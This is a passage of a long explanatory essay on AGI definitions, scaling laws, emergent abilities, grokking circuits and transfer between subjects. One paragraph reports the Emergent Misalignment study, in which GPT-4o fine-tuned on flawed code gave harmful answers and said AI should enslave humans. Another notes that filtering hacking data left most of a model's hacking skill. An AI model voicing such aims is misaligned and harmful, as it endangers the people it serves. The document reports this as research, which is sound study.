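In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website, so Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra have no official scores. The framework consists of tasks and examples that anyone can use to grade a model, so different graders may arrive at different totals.

Since the standard is an educated adult, superhuman ability adds no points. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so solving open problems, as later models did, would not have raised its score. An abacus, even with a program and unlimited rods, could never score more than 3%, because arithmetic is worth 2% and speed at simple sums another 1%.

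These definitions require choosing which abilities to include and how much weight to give each one. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that one standard version of the theory of human intelligence has 16 broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. If those six had been included with equal weight and GPT-5 had scored zero on them, its total would have been about 36%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half the weight to sensing and moving, so a program without those abilities could not score above 50%.

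*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with a list of abilities that its proponents can't revise to suit themselves. But it says they still decide how to set the weights, adapt human tests to machines, and combine the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe equal weights as one of many reasonable options.

### An average that hides a zero

GPT-5 scored 57% overall but zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with the same gap could score 90% and still be seriously impaired, like a person with amnesia. Developers can partly compensate by letting a model read a huge amount of text at once, which works for a while but not for jobs that build on weeks of experience. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

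Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, prefers to change the average. If a system has scores s₁ to sₙ, its generalized mean is:

((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Lower values of p penalize uneven scores more heavily. For a system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another, p = 1 gives the ordinary average, 50. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, 30, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, 18. A system that scores 50 in both domains gets 50 for every value of p. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% (a slightly different total from the one above) to 24%.

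This remedy introduces a new arbitrary choice. A single zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With GPT-5's ten scores, the geometric mean is about 15% if that number is one millionth of full marks, and about 39% if it is one hundredth.

Fourati also simulates a model that is identical to GPT-5 except for a score of 30% in memory storage, and argues that small gains in the weakest area can greatly improve coherence. With the scores in the table above, that change raises the ordinary average only from 57% to 60%. It raises the geometric mean from 15% to 54%, mostly because the model no longer has a score of zero.

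As further evidence, Fourati notes that 24% and 7% are fairly close to GPT-5's and GPT-4's scores on two difficult reasoning tests. But percentages on unrelated tests have no common unit, so the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

The strictest averages also fail for some people. A blind mathematician would score zero for vision, so her geometric mean would be zero, the same as that of something with no abilities at all. A zero in one ability can be disastrous or can leave a mind fully general, and no formula can determine which from the scores alone. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend listing all ten scores, which is less convenient than a single number but lets readers decide which gaps matter to them.

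### Measuring generality instead

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) suggest that researchers measure generality instead of intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that a good system does well on many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks captures what matters, and that a hidden capacity called intelligence explains success. They think evaluation needs only the first assumption.

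In one illustration, three engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The second looks for an "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports, but the sports have incompatible requirements. The third trains a robot for all three and succeeds. The comparison is not quite fair, because the third engineer knew the robot would have to play polo.

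Dhar and colleagues define generality as a model's average performance on tasks drawn from a "task environment". This avoids any claim about a hidden capacity, but someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how often each comes up. Like Legg and Hutter's weights, those frequencies determine how much each task counts toward the score.

They accept that an average is not enough, since one model might fail only at trivial tasks and another only at the hardest. They therefore also plot a model's success against the difficulty of the tasks. If ψ(h) is the share of tasks of difficulty h that the model solves, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves, they define the spread S by:

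S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Generality is then 1/S. The curve is a good idea, but under this formula a narrow model can come out as more general than one that solves every task. If one model solves every task and another solves 1% of the tasks at each level of difficulty, the second has a hundredth of the first's S² and a tenth of its S, so its generality is ten times as high. If sums made up 1% of the tasks at every level, a programmed abacus that could only do sums would score much higher than a person who could do everything.

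### AGI as a sum of money

AI companies have also used economic definitions. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. "Most" could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages, and whether a system qualifies could change as AI alters which work people pay for.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite a news report that OpenAI and Microsoft used a simpler test, treating AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is a quantity, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also make billions. Abacuses would pass the same test if a company sold enough of them. Profit also depends on competition, and two companies with equally general systems might undercut each other until neither made any money.

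Others claim AGI without defining it. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced that AGI had arrived, referring to GPT-6 Astra. Marcus, one of the researchers behind the ten-domain definition, complained that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. The consultancy Forrester agreed with Huang in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, but used its own 2025 definition, which requires learning, collaboration and building tools. Its main evidence was Astra's success on the third version of Chollet's puzzles.

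### Arbitrary choices and purposes

Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem, because they have to choose a basket of goods and different baskets give different rates. A rise in rents matters a great deal to tenants but hardly at all to homeowners. Inflation is still a meaningful measure because we can ask whose spending the basket represents.

Measures of AI can be useful in the same way if someone can say what purpose their weights serve. A firm that wants to automate its accounts could weight tasks by the hours its accountants spend on them. Legg and Hutter's measure is the hardest to defend this way because they meant it to serve every purpose, and no purpose determines which reference machine to use.

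The ten-domain score is an intermediate case. Equal weights match hardly anyone's needs, since few people need hearing exactly as much as mathematics. But what counts as AGI depends only on the choice of domains and tests, not on the weights. A system with full marks in every domain scores 100% under any weights, and also on all of Fourati's averages.

The weights and averages affect how far away 100% seems. GPT-5 came out about 2.4 years after GPT-4. A straight line through their ordinary totals, 27% and 57%, reaches 100% about three and a half years after GPT-5. A line through Fourati's figures, 7% and 24%, takes nearly eleven years. Two models are far too few for a serious forecast, but adding more would not remove the disagreement, because it comes from the choice of average.

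## Whether steady gains produce sudden new abilities

Developers can predict a model's loss accurately. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) cites a forecast that came within 0.2% of the actual loss for a model with 25 billion parameters, despite extrapolating 300 times past the largest training run it was based on. But forecasts of general AI depend on what models will be able to do, and predicting ability from loss is much less certain.

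The philosopher Raphaël Millière says that scaling laws relate a model's size to its errors at guessing the next word, and complains that people discuss them as if they related size to intelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise the same objection in *AI scaling myths*, a 2024 essay on their site AI as Normal Technology. They add that users care about new abilities, and that no law governs when these appear. Larger models have brought new abilities so far, but no known pattern guarantees that this will continue. Improving as the scaling laws predict doesn't guarantee commercial value either. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements were in line with those laws.

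The objection is right that the scaling laws describe loss, not ability. Loss could still be a good guide to ability, just as a barometer measures only air pressure but helps to forecast rain.

### From loss to test scores

Researchers usually predict a model's test score in two stages. They first use its computing power to predict its loss, or the probability it will give to the right answers. They then convert that prediction into a score, using an S-shaped curve fitted to smaller models. This works best when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with equal loss on the same data have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or design. However, the curve varies greatly between tasks, and a lower loss does not always mean a higher score.

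At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the errors of the two stages compound. They predict the score directly from computing power:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. If α is 0.3, ten times the computing power halves −ln Q, which makes the new Q the square root of the old one. If one model scores 4%, the next models, each trained with ten times the computing power of the last, score 20%, 45%, 67% and 82%. The gains grow and then shrink, although one smooth formula produces all of them.

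Krajewski and colleagues tested the formula on 12 benchmarks, using models trained with up to 6.7 times more computing power than the ones they had fitted it to. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on school arithmetic. But they fitted the formula only to models that scored at least five points above chance. So it offers little help with tasks where every small model is guessing, which matter most for sudden abilities.

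Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, are more pessimistic. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell, jumped, rose and then fell, or showed no clear trend. The trends also depended on details of the set-up. Scores on one test of common sense followed a clean trend in one study but not in another, which used a different number of answer choices.

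Some of this irregularity may come from fitting the same type of curve to every task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts a model's scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error across 66 tasks was about 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curves.

Forecasters also need to know whether a link between computing power and benchmark scores fitted to current models will hold for later ones. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that the best 2% of models reach at each level of computing power, and checked whether later models stayed within that limit. Later models did so on four of six benchmarks, with an error below two percentage points, but in mathematics they kept exceeding it. The comparison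 covered only levels of computing power that the earlier models had reached, so it shows that the link is fairly stable over time but doesn't test whether it extends to much larger models.

The exception is important because AI has since advanced most dramatically in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues found that models that had just finished their first stage of training were already near the limit on tests of knowledge but well below it in mathematics. The loss from that first stage is therefore a poor guide to reasoning, which depends heavily on later training.

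### The claim of 2022 and the reply of 2023

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples. On a set of short arithmetic problems, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. Only the version with 175 billion could add and subtract numbers of four or five digits.

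One of their cases bears directly on the abacus objection. In a test called Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that its basic design was at fault and suggested trying another. Google's larger PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the suggested change.

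In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. The score of a model that gets more and more digits right can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise rapidly.

They tested this on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on longer answers jumped suddenly as the models got larger. When they instead counted how many changes each answer needed to be correct, the same answers showed steady improvement. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models beat chance. A short test can easily miss this, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% has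 about a 90% chance of getting nothing right on 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Two of its 39 preferred metrics, both all-or-nothing scores, accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. That share would be less striking if most of the tests used those two metrics anyway. The researchers' experiment with image models is more persuasive. According to Stanford HAI, nobody had claimed emergent abilities for large image models, whose developers use less strict metrics. When the researchers applied stricter ones, jumps appeared there too.

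Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They found that on six emergent tasks the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought this did not explain why the jumps happened or predict the model size at which they would occur. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the critique doesn't identify in advance which metrics will show a jump, or when, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable.

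*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a method that estimates models' general capabilities from standard benchmarks and uses those estimates to predict scores on harder tasks, including some that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The method predicts better than formulas based on computing power or model size.

### Ten correct steps

A simple example shows how a steady improvement can produce a jump. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps, one mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. The chance of success is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power:

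| Success at each step | Success at a ten-step task | Number of steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3% | 1.9 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 6.6 |
| 0.97 | 74% | 23 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 69 |

Raising the success rate at each step, *p*, from 0.70 to 0.97 makes a single step about 1.4 times as likely to succeed and the whole task about 26 times as likely. The last column, ln 0.5 / ln *p*, gives the number of steps in a task that the model can finish half the time. Improving *p* from 0.97 to 0.99 triples that number, though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can hide large practical gains. It also reports that both assumptions fail for real models, because their accuracy changes during a long task and they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

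A jump computed from smooth parts is still real. A company can't use a program that finishes 3% of its jobs but may well buy one that finishes 74%. The giant cluster in a random network is also real, though it follows from a smooth formula. A metric that gives partial credit isn't automatically truer than one that doesn't. Counting correct digits may help someone study how well a model does arithmetic, but a bank wants to know how many sums it gets right.

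But a jump of this kind is no reason to think that anything new has happened inside the model. A clerk who makes fewer slips on an abacus can add longer columns without learning a new method. The ten-step example therefore fits the premise that scaling enlarges what a system already does. It shows only that more of the same can make a useless system useful. To refute the premise, we would need evidence that the model's procedure had changed.

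### Same size, different results

Some jumps remain under continuous metrics. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The networks differed in size and in random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some networks succeeding and others of the same size failing. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error.

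The share of successful networks rose gradually with size. Suppose it is 20% at one size, 45% at the next and 80% at the third. If a developer trains only one network at each size, the most likely outcome, with a chance of about 35%, is failure at the first two sizes and success at the third. The developer may then conclude that the third size crossed a threshold. Another developer might see success at the first size. Zhao and colleagues did find real thresholds, but they were much lower than single runs would suggest. Networks with only one layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, and successes began to appear at three layers.

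The same pattern appeared in language models. The researchers reset the last part of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and retrained it on a mixture that was 10% multiple-choice questions, repeating this 80 times. Only some of the copies learned to answer in the required format. A version three times larger learned the format every time.

These results count against both sides. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation does not account for a gap that remains under a continuous metric, and Wei and colleagues cannot tell a threshold from luck using single curves. Perhaps forecasts should give the probability that a model of a given size will have a new ability, rather than the size at which the ability will appear.

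### From a table of sums to a method

A network that changes its procedure would be stronger evidence against the abacus objection. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found one and worked out what it was doing. Its task was addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, where 113 is subtracted from any total above 112, so 100 + 50 is 37. They trained a one-layer network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums (113 × 113) and tested it on the rest.

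The network quickly got every training sum right but failed on the others, so at that point it had done little more than memorize the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

The method it had learned treats numbers as rotations:

1. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that 113 steps make a whole number of turns.
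2. It combines the angles for *a* and *b* into the angle for *a* + *b*, using the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. Passing the top of the clock needs no special rule, because a full turn leads back to the same place.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it turns back by the angle for *c* and takes the cosine of what remains. The cosine is 1, its maximum, when *c* is correct.

One circle would barely separate neighbouring answers. If each number were 1/113 of a turn from the next, an answer off by one would still score 0.998 out of 1. The network therefore uses five circles, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. The correct answer scores 1 on each circle, for a total of 5, while an answer off by one totals about −2 if the circles count equally.

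Nobody programmed this in, and the researchers had to recover it from the weights. They first broke the weights that represent the numbers into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong, and the later parts of the network used five of them. They next found that the sines and cosines of those five frequencies accounted for almost everything in the weights that produce the answer. Finally, they removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five did serious damage, but removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70%, which should not happen if the network were using a table of memorized answers.

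Knowing the method, they could follow its growth during training:

| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorizes the training sums | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Builds the rotation method alongside the memorized answers | Low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Loses the memorized answers | Rises to nearly 100% |

The method formed over thousands of passes, but the test score rose only when the memorized answers faded. They faded because the training procedure also penalized large weights, and the method needs smaller weights than memorization does. Without this penalty or something like it, the networks never switched from memorized answers to the method.

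This is a counterexample to the premise of the abacus objection, since more training replaced a table of answers with a method for working them out, while the network's design stayed the same. But the extra training only repeated the same sums, with no new data and no increase in the network's size.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained networks of many sizes on division on such a clock. The smallest failed. Somewhat larger ones learned the general method without delay, even when they had room to memorize every training example. Still larger ones memorized the examples first and learned the method later. Larger networks do both faster, but memorizing speeds up more, so the delayed jump is partly a result of the network's size.

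Researchers have since found similar methods in other networks, though sometimes only with the right tool. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained to multiply on a clock turn multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. On a clock with seven hours, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. An earlier analysis had made the networks seem much messier because it looked for the waves that suit addition and missed the ones that suit multiplication. Failing to find a method in a network's weights therefore doesn't show that the network has only memorized a table of answers.

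### Circuits that copy a pattern

A second well-studied change happens in networks trained on ordinary text. If an unfamiliar name such as "Orla Quist" appears in a story, a reader who sees "Orla" again will expect "Quist" to follow. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how language models learn to make the same prediction. Doing so takes two attention heads, which are parts of a model that select the earlier words relevant to the current prediction.

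The first head attaches to each word a record of the word before it, so "Quist" carries the record "Orla". When "Orla" comes up again, the second head, called an induction head, finds a word with that record, "Quist", and makes it more likely as the next word. The pair can also continue sequences of random words, which no table of common phrases could do.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, and *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. As induction heads formed, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of this improvement. In large models, the evidence that the heads cause the improvement is mostly correlational.

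Models with one layer do not form these circuits, because the second head needs the output of the first. A second layer has the same design as the first, but together they can carry out a procedure that one layer can't. This is a clearer case against "more of the same" than the clock sums, because the models differ in size. Using examples in a prompt is also a fairly general skill, and *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions the argument that improvements in it explain many of the emergent abilities on the 2022 list.

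Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, connect such circuits with the results on random seeds. They examined models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, ten of each size, at many points in training. The ability to continue a repeated pattern appeared suddenly and at a different time in each model. It appeared earlier on average in larger models, and some small models never acquired it.

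They then took a model from just before the change and replaced the attention patterns in 16 of its attention heads with those from just after it. This alone restored most of the new ability. The researchers were tracking the probability of the right answer, which is a continuous measure, so the experiment shows that the jump came from a specific change inside the model and not from how answers were scored.

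### Smooth curves made of jumps

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for how a model could learn in jumps while its loss falls smoothly. In this account, a model learns many separate skills, starting with those that are useful most often. Suppose the *n*th skill's usefulness is proportional to 1/*n*². The loss that remains after the model has learned *n* skills is then roughly proportional to 1/*n*, so learning ten times as many skills cuts the remaining loss by about 90%. The model learns each skill all at once, but each one reduces the total loss so little that the curve looks smooth.

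On this theory, a smooth scaling law is not evidence that scaling only improves the abilities a model already has. It is not evidence of growing generality either, because the model could just be acquiring more narrow skills. Support for the theory from real language models is tentative. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points out that a jump on one task may also reflect several partial skills instead of a single reusable one.

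Some findings from small networks carry over to larger ones. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that three language models add numbers by a version of the rotation method. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalization in a model with seven billion parameters. They report that benchmark scores rose well after the loss on related training text had levelled off, at different times for different subjects. But they grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to get them right consistently. This builds a rise into each group's curve, so the delay is more informative than the sharpness of the rise.

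Even perfect agreement between small and large models would leave the main question open. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one circuit for one task, and their measures could not predict when the jump would come. Their network also learned only clock addition, and the only numbers it can take as input are 0 to 112. It found a general method because clock addition has a compact one, which training favoured over memorising a table of answers. Nobody knows whether general intelligence also has a compact method, or whether training on text and tasks would favour it over an ever longer list of skills.

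## Whether gains in one kind of task spread to others

A critic can accept that training produces real methods, as it did for clock addition, and still expect each method to help only with its own kind of task. This part of the abacus objection is the easiest to test, because researchers can train a model on one subject and check whether it improves at others.

Psychologists use the term "transfer" for gains in one task that carry over to another. Near transfer is between closely related tasks, and far transfer is between tasks with little in common. Even an abacus has near transfer of a sort, since extra rods allow longer subtractions as well as longer sums. Someone who accepts the abacus objection can therefore grant that training in mathematics might improve a model's physics, but should expect no improvement in its legal drafting. People who think a large enough increase in quantity produces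 a difference in kind expect gains to spread to distant subjects, and to spread further as models grow.

A model can be good at many subjects without any transfer between them if its developers trained it on each one. It would then be like ten thousand hand-written programs stored in one place. So the most useful evidence about transfer is a change in a skill that nobody trained.

### Programs for one game

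In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Like Deep Blue, it could play only one game. DeepMind's later system AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but the company trained a separate network from scratch for each. Nothing a network learned about chess therefore helped another play Go.

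General-purpose models are different, because the same model can write software, answer legal questions and play strategy video games. One such game is Slay the Spire, in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting through a tower. Mantell and Stewart reported in Epoch AI's newsletter in October 2026 that within six months the best models had gone from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

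The models' range is much wider than AlphaGo's, but it is weak evidence of transfer, because the web is full of advice on popular games and outsiders don't know which games developers use in training. The models may have become better at long plans of every kind, or they may have had more practice at games like this one.

### Training on one subject at a time

Researchers can separate these explanations by training a copy of a model on mathematics alone and comparing it with the original on other subjects. Suppose its mathematics score rises from 40% to 60% and its law score from 50% to 55%. The relative gains are 50% and 10%, so by this measure a fifth of the improvement has spread to law.

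Maggie Huan and colleagues used a ratio of this kind in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not spread to other areas. Because these models differed in many ways, the researchers also trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics problems only. Some copies learned to imitate worked solutions word by word. Others learned through reinforcement learning, writing their own solutions and receiving a reward when the answer was right. The copies trained with rewards also improved in other areas, while those trained by imitation often lost general abilities.

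The subject was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the method. Imitation changed the model's internal workings and its choice of words much more than rewards did. This may be because a model learning from rewards practises on solutions it already tends to write, while a model learning by imitation has to adopt somebody else's style, even where its own worked well.

Training on logic puzzles can improve a model's mathematics too. In *Logic-RL* (2025), Tian Xie and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If Ann says "Ben and I are both knaves", she must be lying, because a knight would not call herself a knave. Ann is therefore a knave, and Ben is a knight. After training, the model's scores rose by 125% on one American mathematics competition and 38% on another. These are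 relative gains, and the larger one started from a low base. A rise from 8% to 18%, for example, is a gain of 125%.

Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) found a limit to such gains when they used reinforcement learning to train a model on 92,000 problems from six areas. The model improved easily at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other areas, but it needed direct training to improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. The first three areas are common in the text that models first learn from, so training on other areas may only have helped the model use what it already knew.

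*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, reports that rewarding a small model for correct answers raised its score on a mathematics test by 29.1 points, while rewarding it at random raised the score by 21.4. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the gain must have come from abilities the model already had. Random rewards often failed to help models from other companies. Training on one kind of task can still improve performance on others by encouraging a useful habit. A student who takes up logic puzzles, for example, may start checking her algebra and get better marks without learning any new algebra. This is a form of transfer, but a much more modest one than acquiring new skills in every subject.

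Experiments on the first stage of training avoid part of this problem, because the model starts with no abilities to uncover. For *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, some on data that included computer code and some on data without it. Adding code raised scores by up to 8.2% on reasoning in ordinary language and 4.2% on knowledge of the world, and made the models twelve times better at programming. These percentages are relative, so a gain of 8.2% raises a score of 50% to about 54%. Code therefore improved other abilities far less than it improved programming, and too large a share of it damaged the models' factual knowledge.

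Training a model on one narrow task can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. This is hard to explain if a model is only a collection of separate skills, since training one of them should not have changed the others. It is not evidence that intelligence spreads, however, because the model had not gained an ability.

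People also show less transfer than we might expect. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had volunteers practise estimating the areas of rectangles, and found that their estimates for other shapes improved much less. In 2017 Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of chess, music and memory training, and found that those with good control groups showed little sign of improvement in general ability. A critic who requires every kind of practice to improve unrelated skills would have to conclude that people lack general intelligence. But people can learn an unfamiliar subject reasonably quickly, and that may be a fairer test for machines.

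### Removing a subject from training

The opposite experiment is to leave a subject out of training and see how much of the skill remains. The Chinese company Moonshot did this for safety reasons when it removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

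The filtered model kept 48 of the 57.5 points that the unfiltered model had gained over its predecessor, or about 83%. This slightly understates the loss, because scores are compressed near the top of a test. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Measured by the logarithm of the odds of success, as in Epoch AI's formula, about 73% of the gain remained.

A model could learn to hack without being trained on hacking. An attacker has to read code, work out what it will do with input its author did not expect, and try one idea after another, and ordinary programming teaches all of these skills. If most of a model's hacking ability came from programming, filtering hacking out of the training data is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

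There are other explanations, since a filter can miss things and material on defending a system often describes the attacks. The predecessor is also a poor control, because Moonshot may have changed the model's size, training methods and use of tools between versions. Comparing 90.5% with 81% is more reliable, but it shows only that the removed material raised the score by 9.5 points when added to everything else the model had learned.

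Even if the remaining skill came from programming, this would be fairly near transfer. A model that could design drugs after its developers removed all chemistry and biology from its training data would be much stronger evidence against the abacus objection.

### Discoveries in mathematics and biology

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checkable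 code. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that it ran to more than 250,000 pages and was unreadable.

Anthropic posted another proof, only five pages long, on 2 December. It settles the invariant subspace problem, which concerns transformations of a space with infinitely many dimensions. A spinning globe moves almost every point but keeps its axis in place. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every transformation of a certain kind must similarly keep some smaller part of the space within itself. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explained in December 2026 that an internal Anthropic model had found a counterexample, so the answer is no.

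A critic might compare the 17 million lines to Roitblat's search through arrangements of dominoes, which finds the answer without insight, but that comparison is much less convincing for a five-page argument that specialists had missed. OpenAI's models have also produced a proof of the Yang–Mills problem in mathematical physics. Its written form is 1,147 pages long, according to *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026).

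These results in mathematics go much further than most critics thought possible, but they are little evidence that gains spread to other subjects. Mathematics is one of the subjects in which developers train models most intensively, because a computer can check the answers. Large gains in mathematics after much more training in mathematics are consistent with the abacus objection.

Protein design is better evidence of breadth. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs work by attaching to a target protein in the body. Biologists usually design new proteins with specialised programs, but OpenAI had its general-purpose GPT-6 models design them by reasoning and writing code. Laboratories made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 of them, or about 11%, attached to their targets (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt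 to lab*).

A protein picked at random would almost never attach to a chosen target, so 11% is far better than chance. The specialised program RFdiffusion succeeded with about 19% of its designs in 2023, though on different targets. A general model can therefore do useful work in a field where specialised programs had been the norm. But specialised models also supplied amino-acid sequences and chose candidates. Outsiders also don't know how much biology was in GPT-6's training, so skill at mathematics and programming may explain only part of the result.

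### Frozen skills

A system that learns nothing after training can have a very broad range of skills and still fail as soon as something changes. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay first published as "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", defines general intelligence by the ability to learn quickly from little new data. It argues that no list of slowly acquired skills can replace this ability.

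The main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league in the video game StarCraft II. It began by imitating human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a professional who reached the same level at 35 after playing 16 hours a day since birth would have practiced for only 23 years, and so would have learned more than 2,500 times faster. AlphaStar also stopped learning when its training ended, while players who met it repeatedly could look for its weaknesses. According to the essay, a person who lost a match of five games would therefore probably win one of a hundred games spread over a month.

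The essay also claims that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, despite all their training and use. This was its most testable claim, and a year later it is plainly wrong. The models that have since produced such ideas had fixed weights at the time, so fixed weights do not prevent a system from finding something new.

Its claim that models can't adapt to unfamiliar situations also looks much weaker. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's puzzles, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. Its designers checked that people can solve every game. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, two leading models from the first half of 2026 scored 0.43% and 0.18%. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9%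 with a set-up that preserved its reasoning between moves.

The number of moves matters more here than the score. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 had expected that even successful machines would need far more exploration than people. They tested about 500 members of the public, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with the median person who completed each level. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer moves than that person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote down the rules it discovered in its own shorthand, which recorded where objects were and the order in which moves had to be made.

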